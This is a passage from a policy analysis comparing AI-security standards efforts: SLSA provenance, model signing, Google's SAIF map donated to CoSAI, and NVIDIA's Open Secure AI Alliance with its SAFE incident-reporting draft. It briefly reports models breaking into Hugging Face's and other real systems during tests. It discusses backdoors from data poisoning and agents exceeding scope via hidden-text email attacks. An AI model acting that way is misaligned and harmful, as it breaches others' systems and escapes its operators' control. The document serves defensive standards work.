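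Even at level 3, the shop learns only where the package came from. If an attacker gets harmful code into Ana's repository, the service will build it and sign an accurate record. In March 2024, malicious commits put a backdoor into xz-utils, a compression library found in Linux distributions. Projects can guard against this by having a second person review each change, which SLSA originally required at its highest level.

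### What version 1.0 left out

SLSA is based on Binary Authorization for Borg, an internal Google system that checks the origin of software before it runs in the company's data centres. Google published the general version in June 2021 with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation project that now hosts it. Brian Behlendorf, then OpenSSF's general manager, argued that tracing software is meaningful only if everyone in the supply chain takes part, so SLSA "needed to become an open specification", as LinuxSecurity quotes him.

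SLSA has some of the network benefit that SAIF lacks, because a provenance record is more useful when more tools can read it. This benefit is weaker than MCP's, because a package still works without provenance, and SLSA recommends its record format but doesn't require it.

SLSA version 0.1 had a single scale of four levels that mixed requirements for source code, builds and provenance. The top level required two-person review and hermetic builds, which use only inputs declared in advance and cannot fetch anything else from the internet. A project that was strong in one area could not reach a higher level if it was weak in another.

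In April 2023, SLSA version 1.0 replaced the single set of levels with separate tracks, of which only the build track was ready. OpenSSF explained when it published the draft that build levels 1 to 3 roughly matched the old levels 1 to 3 without the source requirements. A build level 4 and a source track were planned. One specialist interviewed by ReversingLabs expected the change to help adoption but thought some of the lost requirements would have to return after "a bit of politicking".

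The source requirements returned in version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November 2025, more than two and a half years after version 1.0. The new source track is more thorough than the original rules. Level 2 covers the history and provenance of the source code, level 3 requires continuous enforcement of technical controls, and level 4 brings back two-person review. Version 1.2 has no build level 4, so hermetic builds are still not required.

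Postponing these parts made SLSA easier to adopt but also made its badge less meaningful. From 2023 to 2025, a project could truthfully advertise the highest SLSA level even if nobody had ever reviewed its code.

### Who built SLSA in, and who struggled with it

The npm registry for JavaScript packages began displaying build provenance in April 2023. Microsoft's GitHub, which owns npm, made attestations generally available to projects on its build service in June 2024. PyPI, the main registry for Python, has accepted attestations since November 2024, and GitLab's build software can also generate SLSA provenance. Microsoft competes with Google in cloud computing and AI, so its support is good evidence that SLSA is more than a Google product.

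These platforms also take over most of the work. Ana doesn't need to write software to generate and sign provenance if her build service does it, and when GitHub adds the feature, millions of projects can use it. OpenSSF had this in mind when it released version 1.0 and described the operators of registries and build platforms as "the bridge between the producers and consumers" of software.

Where projects had to do more themselves, many had trouble. *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* (Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues, 2024) examines GitHub issues, which are public threads for bugs, questions and suggestions, from June 2021 to September 2023. The researchers searched 233 repositories that belonged to the SLSA project or used its tools. After filtering by keyword and removing automated messages, they had 1,523 issues about SLSA. They used software to sort these into topics,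 then grouped the topics into four challenges.

| Challenge | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complex implementation | 901 | A user could not work out which file path to give the provenance tool |
| Unclear communication | 357 | Readers were confused by terms such as "hosted" and "hermetic build" |
| Limited feasibility | 219 | A project with one maintainer has nobody to do the second review |
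| Unclear relevance | 46 | Users could not tell which attacks SLSA prevents |

Tamanna and colleagues read only 179 of the issues closely, up to 20 from each of nine topic groups, and counted the rest by how the software had sorted them. The 901 therefore include issues about version control and defects that may have been routine maintenance, which makes the proportions weaker evidence than the examples. The sample also consists of projects that had already tried SLSA or were developing it, so it is little guide to firms that never tried it.

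Earlier studies that Tamanna and colleagues summarise also found SLSA hard to adopt. Among 90 projects in the Java, Python and npm ecosystems, most of the leading ones struggled to meet SLSA's core requirement. In a 2023 survey by OpenSSF and others, more than half of the participants found certain practices, including hermetic builds, difficult. Nineteen practitioners from 17 companies considered SLSA promising but had trouble fitting it into their own systems.

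Better tools may not be enough to secure adoption. *Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security Through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) cites interviews in which practitioners had tools for signing and checking software, but low awareness and resistance within their organisations held back their use. All the numerical findings above predate GitHub's attestations and PyPI's support, so they probably overstate how hard build provenance is now. They are more relevant to the source track, because a build service can sign a record for a lone maintainer but can't supply a second reviewer.

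### Extending the idea to AI models

AI models also pass through several teams. Google (2025) describes one team training a large model, another adapting it to a task, and a third building it into an application. These teams may work for different companies, and they often exchange models through online libraries called hubs, such as Kaggle and Hugging Face. OpenSSF points out that nothing on these hubs shows whether an uploaded model matches the one its makers intended to release.

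Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer developed a remedy with OpenSSF. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presented it. A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into units the model can process. The publisher's software computes a hash for each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The user's software computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest. If someone with access to the hub has replaced the weights, the hash of the weights no longer matches and the check fails.

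One signature covers the whole collection, so the publisher doesn't have to sign each file and the user can check only the files they need. Publishers can sign with a long-lived key or through Sigstore, a free service that issues short-lived certificates tied to the signer's identity, which leaves no permanent key to steal. The manifest uses in-toto, the framework for signed statements that SLSA also uses for provenance.

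So far the specification covers less than SLSA does. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the supply-chain workstream of an industry group, sets out three levels of maturity:

1. A signature ties the model's files to their creator.
2. Signatures link a model to the models and other components from which its makers derived it.
3. Signed records describe how the makers trained the model and what properties it has, and software checks these records against the user's rules.

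The OpenSSF tool provides the first level. The other two need signed provenance, which was still planned for future releases according to the copy of the guide that the coalition was distributing in March 2026. A signed model therefore doesn't reach even SLSA's build level 1, which requires a record of how the producer made the file.

The missing record matters because signing doesn't protect against data poisoning. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned documents and then signs the model, the signature will be valid, but the model will still contain the backdoor. The guide acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance or robustness. It also recommends signing as early as possible, since an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. But its claim that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" is too strong,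 because a producer can be negligent in choosing its training data and still sign the model correctly.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. It is less clear whether Kaggle, which Google owns, has adopted signing. In mid-2025 HiddenLayer wrote that Google was "prototyping" signing there. OpenSSF lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated signing but also describes the work as an experiment. NVIDIA and Google both helped write the specification, so their use of it is weaker evidence of a shared standard than Microsoft's use of SLSA.

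### Results on the five tests

The results for zero trust refer to NIST's principles, because BeyondCorp itself remains Google's design and product.

| Test | Zero trust | SLSA |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral ownership | Yes: NIST publishes the text, without US copyright | Yes: OpenSSF hosts it |
| Rivals' vote on the text | No: NIST consulted industry and then decided | Partly: a steering group from several organisations leads the work, and drafts go out for public comment |
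| Use beyond the author's customers | Yes: US agencies and many competing vendors | Yes: GitHub, npm, PyPI and GitLab |
| Outside checking | No: the text has no certificate or pass mark | Partly: anyone can verify a signature, but not the security of the platform behind it |
| Requirement in contract or law | Yes, for US civilian agencies | No general requirement |

The zero trust text is neutrally owned, with the small qualification that at least one patent holder told NIST that following the guidance might require using its patents. The holder promised either to make no such claim or to license the patents on reasonable terms, possibly for a fee.

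SLSA is easier for outsiders to check than zero trust or SAIF, since the shop in the example can test Ana's package without having to trust her, though it must still trust the build platform. A signature proves that GitHub, for instance, produced a record, but the shop can't see whether GitHub isolates its builds as level 3 requires. For this reason, some practitioners in Tamanna and colleagues' study wanted a separate track for the security of build systems.

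Executive Order 14028 also called for more secure software supply chains, but it could not have required SLSA by name because President Biden signed it a month before Google published SLSA. SLSA has spread mainly because a few large platforms took on the work of generating provenance for everyone else.

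## The transfer of Google's framework to the Coalition for Secure AI

SLSA spread after Google shared control of it with OpenSSF, and Google later tried something similar with SAIF. In July 2024, it launched an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), with several competitors. In September 2025, it gave CoSAI the data behind SAIF's risk map. Competitors can now vote on changes to CoSAI's copy of the map, while Google still publishes its own version.

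### A coalition with competitors among its founders

Google announced CoSAI at the Aspen Security Forum on 18 July 2024. Adkins and Venables (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that Google had worked for a year "to pull this coalition together". The other 13 founders were Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, PayPal and Wiz. Meta was the most obvious company missing from the list. Amazon and Microsoft compete with Google in cloud computing, and Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI sell rival models.

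The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an Open Project hosted by OASIS Open, which publishes standards and open-source software. Anyone may contribute to an Open Project, but the organisations that pay for it govern it.

In its charter, CoSAI (2024) described a "patchwork of guidelines and standards" that made AI hard to secure. The charter covers attacks such as model theft, data poisoning and prompt injection. It leaves out misinformation, hallucinations, hateful content, bias, and the use of AI to write malware or phishing messages. OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022) allow the coalition to narrow or clarify this scope later, but not widen it.

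The founders set up three workstreams:

- **Supply chain security** would extend SLSA's provenance records to AI models, for instance to show who trained a model and whether anyone has tampered with it since.
- **Preparing defenders** would work out which defences organisations should invest in as AI makes attackers more capable.
- **Risk governance** would produce a list of risks and controls, a checklist, and a scorecard with which firms could assess their AI products.

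CoSAI added a fourth workstream, on secure design for agents, within its first year.

Google already had frameworks for two of the original subjects, SLSA for the supply chain and SAIF for risks and controls. Google's announcement said the new forum would "leverage Google's Secure AI Framework", but the charter called SAIF "separate from this initiative" and left Google to decide whether to contribute any of it. The other founders therefore joined without being promised a chance to edit SAIF and without committing to use it.

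### What a seat costs and what it buys

A governing board sets the coalition's direction and approves its official releases, and a technical steering committee supervises the work. CoSAI listed David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco as the board's co-chairs in July 2026. J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic have led the steering committee since it formed, as OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024) announced.

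Every sponsor may appoint one voting member of the board if it signs an agreement to license its contributions. The steering committee sends one more member. OASIS Open's *Membership Agreement* (2025) bases each sponsor's annual dues on its size.

| Sponsor | Annual dues |
|---|---|
| Trade association, university, local government, or national agency from a developing economy | $1,300 |
| Fewer than 10 employees | $2,600 |
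| 10–99 employees | $6,300 |
| 100–499 employees | $12,500 |
| 500–1,999 employees | $19,000 |
| 2,000 or more employees | $31,500 |
| Premier sponsor of any size | $70,000 |

Higher dues don't buy more votes on the board. A start-up with nine employees pays $2,600 and Google pays $70,000, but each has one vote.

The steering committee is less open, because only founding and premier sponsors have a right to a seat under the governance rules CoSAI (2024) approved in August 2024 and amended in October 2025. A large company that joins later must pay an extra $38,500 a year to guarantee a seat. Based on the sponsor lists OASIS published in September 2025 and February 2026, 18 companies qualify. Organisations that don't sponsor CoSAI get at least two seats and at most one per workstream, and the board chooses who fills them. Each legal entity has at most one vote on the committee, and the committee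 picks its board representative from the non-sponsors so that no company has two votes on the board.

The committee and the workstreams use lazy consensus for routine changes, meaning a proposal goes ahead unless someone objects. The proposer should allow at least seven working days for comments. For a finished document, the workstream's contributors must agree on the text, the committee and the board have five days to review it, and a majority of the full committee must vote for it. The board then has three to five days to raise objections, and can hold a vote.

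Google has one vote on a committee of about 20 and no veto. This gives its competitors more formal power over CoSAI's texts than Anthropic's competitors have over MCP, where two lead maintainers can block any decision. Anyone who signs the contributor agreement can also propose changes for free, even without a sponsor's backing.

### What Google gave and what it kept

OASIS announced the donation on 16 September 2025, fourteen months after the coalition's launch. OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, saying Google was "contributing this framework", but the announcement describes the donation more narrowly, as data from SAIF that included the risk map, now called the CoSAI Risk Map. It doesn't mention SAIF's six elements or its implementation guide. CoSAI later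 archived a version of Google's questionnaire, so the questionnaire seems to have come with the map.

CoSAI keeps the map's components, risks, controls and roles in structured files that software can read. A company could load them into its compliance-tracking software, which could then list every control against prompt injection for each of its chatbots. With Google's web pages, an employee would have to copy the list by hand and notice when Google changed it.

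The coalition licenses its documents and data under CC BY 4.0 and its source code under Apache 2.0. Both licences allow anyone to copy, alter and sell the material as long as they give credit or keep the required notices, and Google can't withdraw that permission. OASIS also promises lasting public access to contributions, and its rules forbid deleting them. Google's competitors could therefore keep working on the map even if Google lost interest in AI security.

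Google kept the SAIF name and its own website, where it still offers a tour of its risk map and hosts the controls, questionnaires and agent extension. OASIS's rules help explain why the donated map has a different name. An Open Project can include a trademark only if OASIS owns it or OASIS's directors approve, and OASIS Open tells projects in its handbook to have existing trademarks transferred. Google might therefore have had to give up control of a name it uses to promote its own work if it had called the donated map SAIF.

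The change of name has left some oddities in CoSAI's text. In June 2026, the introduction to its map still included the words "We created the Securing AI Framework", although Google calls it the "Secure AI Framework". The initials are the same, and the passage reads like Google's account of why it built SAIF, with the name changed.

A company that claims to follow SAIF could now mean either Google's version or CoSAI's. Google can change its version at any time without a vote by CoSAI's members. Neither organization has to adopt the other's changes.

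### How the map has changed

The donated map and CoSAI's later version differ more in how they present the risks than in which risks they contain.

| Part of the map | As Google donated it | In CoSAI's later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 15 | The same 15 names in November 2025 |
| Agents | One box, "Agent/Plugins" | Separate parts for reasoning, tools, memory, retrieved documents, and inputs and outputs |
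| Roles | 2 | 7 by June 2026 |
| Crosswalks | None | 4 by November 2025 |
| Self-assessment | A questionnaire | An "explorer" that shows the risks and controls for a chosen role |

In November 2025, two months after the donation, CoSAI (2025) matched the map to other frameworks. The document still lists all 15 of Google's risks, from data poisoning to rogue actions, under their original names. It also covers eight controls, all from SAIF.

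CoSAI expanded the part on agents in October 2025, the same month Google announced SAIF 2.0. CoSAI's new components cover many of the same topics as Google's agent map. The timing and the overlap suggest that this material came from Google.

Google's thinking on agents may have reached the coalition even before the donation. In July 2025, two months after Díaz, Kern and Olive proposed human control, limited powers and observability, CoSAI published three similar principles. According to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025), agents should be "Human-governed and Accountable", "Bounded and Resilient", and "Transparent and Verifiable". The two lists match almost one for one, but these ideas are common in security, so the resemblance doesn't prove copying. Still, Google's competitors evidently found nothing in its approach that they wanted to reject.

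The change from two roles to seven is more substantial. Suppose an online shop hires a software firm to build its refund agent on another company's model. Google's scheme puts the model's maker in one role and both the shop and the software firm in the other, "Model Consumers". CoSAI's roles include "Model Provider" and "Application Developer", so the map can make the firm that writes the code responsible for limiting the agent's powers. CoSAI has not finished the conversion, and further down the same June 2026 page, it still assigns controls to the two old roles.

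The four crosswalks match CoSAI's entries with these frameworks:

- MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems
- the OWASP Top 10 for applications built on language models
- STRIDE, Microsoft's six categories of threat to software
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI

For example, prompt injection corresponds to technique AML.T0051 in ATLAS, to the first entry in OWASP's list, and to both "tampering" and "elevation of privilege" in STRIDE. A company that already reports on OWASP's ten risks can use the crosswalk to find CoSAI's controls for most of them. CoSAI had no entry for weaknesses in the vector databases that a model uses to search documents, and only a partial match for two other risks on OWASP's list.

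The crosswalks are less reliable than they look. CoSAI calls them a best effort and warns that the other frameworks' maintainers haven't endorsed them. The November 2025 crosswalk to NIST's framework contains mistakes. It links the control on access to applications with item MS-2.11, citing "Access controls and authentication", but that item is about evaluating fairness and bias. CoSAI also reads "MS" as "Manage", while NIST uses it for "Measure". By April 2026, CoSAI was telling users that software validates the references automatically, but such a check can pass when a code exists but refers to something else.

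It is hard to tell how much of this work Google's competitors did. The mapping document lists its author as the "CoSAI Risk Map Working Group" and names no individuals or employers. Santos, who works at Cisco, wrote a guide to applying the map in a company, and CoSAI promoted the guide in December 2025. His involvement shows that the map has an advocate outside Google, but not that anyone outside Google changed the map.

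### The steps to an OASIS Standard

An approved CoSAI paper is not an OASIS Standard. OASIS has a separate procedure for approving standards, and the coalition's board decides whether to begin it.

1. **Project Specification Draft.** The board puts the text into OASIS's template, gives contributors 14 days' notice and approves it.
2. **Project Specification.** After another 14 days' notice, the board holds a Special Majority Vote.
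3. **Candidate OASIS Standard.** At least three organisations or people submit a Statement of Use, a short declaration that they have successfully used the specification. The board then holds another Special Majority Vote.
4. **OASIS Standard.** The public has 60 days to comment. OASIS then asks its whole membership for consent, and the text becomes a standard if nobody objects.
5. **Submission elsewhere.** The board can ask for the standard to go to ISO, IEC or the International Telecommunication Union, which apply their own rules.

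OASIS Open's *Special Majority* defines the vote as at least two thirds of the voting members in favour and no more than a quarter against. On a board with 40 voting members, a text would need 27 votes in favour, and 11 against would stop it. Google couldn't pass or block a text by itself, but its competitors could do either if enough of them agreed. At least one of the Statements of Use has to come from an OASIS member, according to OASIS Open's *Request a Special Majority Vote to approve a candidate for OASIS Standard*. CoSAI's sponsors are OASIS members, so one of them could provide it.

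CoSAI doesn't appear to have taken any text even to the second step. In a review of its second year, CoSAI (2026) listed six publications, on model signing, incident response, MCP security, the future of agents, agents' identities, and the division of responsibility for AI security. It promised three more, including a maturity model for the AI supply chain and a paper on zero trust. It described none of the nine as a Project Specification or a candidate standard. The coalition's code repositories provide weaker evidence of the same thing. In April 2026 the page for the risk map read "No releases published", but this refers to a GitHub feature, not a vote by the board.

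CoSAI requires everyone who makes a technical contribution to sign a licence agreement, partly so that OASIS could later submit the work to a body such as ISO. Once the board approves a Project Specification, board members and contributors to the specification may not enforce the patents it depends on against those who implement it. This protection applies only to approved specifications, so it doesn't yet cover firms that use the risk map.

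The map would need rewriting first. OASIS expects anyone who writes a Statement of Use to have complied with some or all of a specification's conformance clauses, which set out what an implementation must do. Like SAIF, the map doesn't define what counts as compliance, so CoSAI would have to write the requirements itself. The sponsors would then vote on rules that some of their own products might not meet. They haven't had this difficulty with the papers, which nobody has to follow.

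### Why membership is not use

CoSAI's membership is large but has stopped growing. OASIS counted more than 45 partner organisations in July 2025 and "more than 40" that September. OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) again gave the figure as more than 40 in February 2026, and CoSAI's *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI* gave it as more than 45 that April. These are round numbers, so membership could have changed slightly in either direction. Between July 2025 and February 2026, the list of premier sponsors gained Meta but lost two security companies, Protect AI and Palo Alto Networks.

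Meta's arrival matters more than the total because Meta has trained some of the best-known open models, competes with Google in both AI and advertising, and chose the more expensive kind of sponsorship. Cisco has gone further by donating its own framework, which Santos (2026) describes in *Cisco's Donation of Project CodeGuard to CoSAI* as a set of secure practices for AI agents that write code. Now that a second company has donated a framework, the coalition looks less like an outlet for Google's work.

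Other organisations that write security guidance have joined the steering committee. In March 2025 the board voted unanimously to invite OWASP, which became the first organisation to get a seat without sponsoring the coalition, van der Veer told OWASP's directors in *CosAI welcomes OWASP!* (2025). The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, and the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that works on cloud security, had joined by mid-2026. CoSAI says their presence keeps the groups' efforts aligned. Joining doesn't mean they have adopted the risk map, and OWASP still publishes its own lists of risks. CoSAI is also a charter member of MOSAIC, an effort to make security guidance consistent, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026).

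None of these organisations has to use what CoSAI publishes. The membership agreement requires sponsors to pay dues, respect the project's licences, and follow OASIS's bylaws and antitrust policy, but it doesn't require them to apply any security controls. A sponsor could run an agent with no spending limit, for example. Sponsors can also back other groups, and NVIDIA, a premier sponsor, leads an alliance of its own.

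Companies have other reasons to join. OASIS Open's *Join an Open Project* offers premier sponsors a dedicated press release, featured placement for their logo and the opportunity to "Attract prospects" through the project's website. Many of CoSAI's sponsors sell security products, so the publicity alone may be worth $70,000 a year to them. Sponsors also see their competitors' proposals early and can vote against a result they dislike.

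There is little direct evidence that companies use the risk map. For the coalition's first anniversary, the technology company VE3 said that CoSAI's work had "deeply influenced" its approach to AI security and shaped its internal practices. But VE3 is a sponsor, and it wrote this for a press release two months before Google donated the map. By July 2026, users had given the map's GitHub repository 92 stars and made 35 copies of it. Neither number measures how many companies have put the controls in place, because a star is a kind of bookmark and programmers often copy a repository to propose changes to it. A firm can also apply the map without leaving any trace on GitHub. Better evidence would be customers who ask their suppliers to answer questions based on the map, or compliance products that come with its files installed.

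### Results on the five tests

These results apply to the CoSAI Risk Map. Google's own version of SAIF fails the first two tests because Google owns the text and decides on every change.

| Test | CoSAI Risk Map |
|---|---|
| Neutral ownership | Yes: OASIS hosts it under licences that Google can't revoke |
| Rivals' vote on the text | Yes: each sponsor has one vote on the board, and Google has no veto |
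| Use beyond the author's customers | Unproven: competitors belong to the coalition, but there is little evidence that they or others apply the map |
| Outside checking | No: CoSAI offers no audit, certificate or pass mark |
| Requirement in contract or law | No known requirement, and membership of CoSAI doesn't create one |

Outside checking may even have become less likely. The founders planned a scorecard in 2024, and in July 2026 CoSAI still listed one among the governance workstream's aims. But the explorer that replaced Google's questionnaire shows users their risks and controls "without introducing scoring or maturity grades".

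## Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA, a founding member of CoSAI, started the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026. The coalition promotes free software for securing AI agents, and some of its members have drafted a scheme for reporting AI security incidents. NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation after 37 days, whereas Google took more than two years to give away SAIF's risk map. However, the alliance had no list of controls to hand over.

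### Who joined and who stayed out

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Closed AI tools blocked part of Hugging Face's investigation because they couldn't tell defenders from attackers, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. NVIDIA, which sells chips to companies that run such models, concluded that defenders need AI tools they can inspect and control.

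News reports disagree about how many organisations founded the alliance. The count is roughly two dozen in SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), 35 in StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches with 35 Members* and more than 40 in Linuxiac's *NVIDIA and Linux Foundation Form Open Secure AI Alliance*. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, wrote "nearly 40". NVIDIA has since added later members to its launch post, so the original number can't be confirmed there. The post now lists 122 "inaugural partners", including Amazon, which joined on 4 August. By then the alliance had more than 120 members, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

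Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did not join at the launch, and none is among the 122. Meta and the chipmaker AMD are missing too. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was concerned about people turning open-weight models into weapons and called for mandatory safety testing of all AI models.

The absent companies don't seem to object to the Linux Foundation itself. In March 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped fund $12.5 million in grants for open-source security (Linux Foundation, 2026). Google also has an indirect link to the alliance through Wiz, a security company it agreed to buy in 2025. Still, their absence leaves a large gap. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at the software company Exabeam, argued that the major model developers "need to be at the table" and the industry needs rules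 on who is liable when an agent exceeds its scope.

Amazon belongs to both coalitions. It brought the alliance Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, and Cedar, a language for writing rules about what an agent may do. Amazon and Intel, another member, also design AI chips, so the alliance includes some of NVIDIA's direct competitors.

### Software in place of advice

SAIF advises a firm to limit its agents' permissions, but the firm has to work out how. Several alliance members offer software that helps limit those permissions.

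| Part of the agent's system | Contribution | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | SPIFFE/SPIRE, which HPE helps to develop | Verifies which agent or service is making a request |
| Permissions | Cedar, from Amazon | Enforces fixed limits on an agent's actions |
| Runtime | OpenShell, from NVIDIA | Restricts what an agent can see and touch while it runs |
| Testing | PyRIT and RAMPART, from Microsoft | Runs simulated attacks and turns the findings into repeatable tests |
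| Records | ADR, from Uber | Reconstructs an agent's activity from prompt to outcome |
| Policy | asago, from Red Hat | Links an organisation's written rules to what its agents may do |

The online shop with the refund agent could use three of these. A Cedar rule could block any refund above the price of the order. RAMPART could rerun the attack that hides text in an email whenever the shop changed its agent. If money still went missing, ADR could show which email the agent had read before it paid.

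Free software can also change a firm's incentives. In the earlier example, the controls cost a firm 5 and saved it 3. If ready-made tools cut the cost to 2, the firm would gain from the controls whatever its competitor did. The cost would fall by less than it seems, though, because the firm would still have to choose its limits, write the rules and keep them up to date.

The alliance doesn't appear to own most of this software. Hugging Face has offered Safetensors, its format for storing model weights safely, to the PyTorch Foundation. NVIDIA also lists Cisco's Project CodeGuard among the alliance's tools, but CoSAI keeps the project in its own repositories. The alliance resembles a catalogue of its members' work, and if a company stops maintaining its tool, the other members may have to take over the code.

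Several contributions rely on NVIDIA's products. Cisco's DefenseClaw runs on top of OpenShell, Okta is showing how agents inside OpenShell can connect to business applications, and CrowdStrike is adapting one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models for cyber defence. The code is open, so a competitor could build a replacement for OpenShell. But if firms adopted these tools together, NVIDIA would have a head start regardless of who owned the alliance.

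Muncaster quotes Gene Moody, a technology executive at the security company Action1, who doubted that the alliance would have much effect. Moody pointed out that anyone who runs an open model on a private computer can remove its safety controls. This is a serious objection to relying on such controls to prevent deliberate misuse, but it matters less to the shop, which has no reason to remove its own refund limit.

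### One incident's path through SAFE

The alliance's main written proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting security incidents and near misses involving AI. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members drafted it as a request for comments, a public draft that anyone can discuss and propose changes to. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports so the whole industry can learn from them.

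Members would have to report an AI system that gets into someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses.

Suppose a software firm builds the refund agent and tests it on what it believes is a dummy copy of a courier's tracking system, but an employee has entered the wrong address and the agent reads real people's delivery records. The firm can't excuse itself by saying it thought the system was a simulation because, according to the draft quoted in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

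The deadlines below come from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive. The example assumes that they all run from the moment of discovery.

| Deadline | What the draft asks for | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations | Calls the courier on Thursday |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure | Sends warnings by Sunday |
| Four business days | Submit a confidential initial report to SAFE | Files the report by the following Wednesday |
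| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | Explains that it tested the agent on a live system |
| 90 days | Report on the repairs | Describes its new checks on test addresses |

The firm also has to preserve the evidence. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), the evidence could include prompts, tool calls, credentials, approvals, versions of the model and its safeguards, and a full timeline. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, "is the flight recorder". Much of the evidence would come from it.

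SAFE's reviewers would then look for causes outside the model. They might ask whether the employee had a way to confirm the address, whether anyone was monitoring the test, and whether a supplier had changed something the firm relied on. If other members had reported similar accidents, SAFE would treat the weakness as a recurring failure and recommend controls against it.

The draft's possible recommendations for unintended access to real systems include blocking an agent's outgoing connections by default, listing the targets it may contact, and stopping it automatically when its permitted scope is unclear. A list of permitted targets would have kept the refund agent from reaching the courier. SAFE could also publish such a recommendation as a reusable test or a policy that software can read. An auditor could check for a blocked connection much more easily than for SAIF's "well-scoped" permissions.

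This process would record the failures that led to each control. SAIF and the CoSAI map explain what their controls are for, but neither shows how often the lack of a given control has caused harm.

### Why a company might not report

A firm that reports an incident to SAFE helps its competitors avoid the same mistake, but risks damage to its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. Axios notes that the draft contains no safe harbour, a rule that would protect companies from legal consequences for what they disclose. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights", and argues that a plaintiff could demand the preserved records in court. NASA, by contrast, removes people's identities from reports before entering them in its database.

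*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven choices that shape a reporting system, including how reporting is enforced, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. SAFE is most detailed about the last of these. On enforcement, the Linux Foundation promises to emphasize learning rather than blame, which may encourage cautious companies to join but gives them little reason to report their worst failures. On anonymity, the initial report is confidential. The firm in the example may have to publish an account of its accident a month later, although its lawyers could use the words "when appropriate" to delay publication.

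Julien Soriano, a vice president at NVIDIA, which helped draft the proposal, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security teams already exchange information about attackers, but it is more embarrassing for a company to tell competitors about a mistake by its own agent.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with the best-known incidents, are also outside the alliance. Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that three of its models had attacked real targets during tests, ten days after OpenAI's disclosure. Both companies published their accounts without SAFE, so they may see little need for it. But SAFE's reviewers would have trouble finding patterns in such failures if the developers of the most capable models sent them nothing.

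SAFE is one of the attempts to improve reporting. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes organisations that collect different information, classify harms in incompatible ways and have different rules about sharing. An exchange could reduce this confusion if many organisations used it, but otherwise it would add another form to fill in.

The proposal was still a draft in September. *AI security has to be built in the open*, on the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, describes SAFE in the present tense, as though it were already collecting reports, but the description appears under the heading "Current Request for Comments".

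### The move to the Linux Foundation

The alliance began with little visible organisation. NVIDIA's launch post names the partners and their tools but no charter, board or workstreams. The Cloud Security Alliance criticised this absence. It had its own interest, since it publishes a rival framework and sits on CoSAI's steering committee, but NVIDIA's post supports the criticism. In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed the alliance.

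NVIDIA moved the alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September. The foundation, a partner since the launch, promised "neutral governance". The journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols welcomed the decision and wondered why NVIDIA hadn't placed the alliance there from the start.

It isn't clear who now makes the alliance's decisions. Its September website carries the Linux Foundation's name and has a form for new members, but doesn't set out a charter, board or voting rules. The SAFE draft recommends that representatives from across the field govern it independently, so that no vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. If the alliance adopts that recommendation, it will still have to decide how many seats NVIDIA and its competitors get. The Linux Foundation's name alone doesn't guarantee competitors a vote, as the veto held by MCP's two lead maintainers shows.

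Google's transfer was slower but gave its competitors more to work with.

| | Google | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
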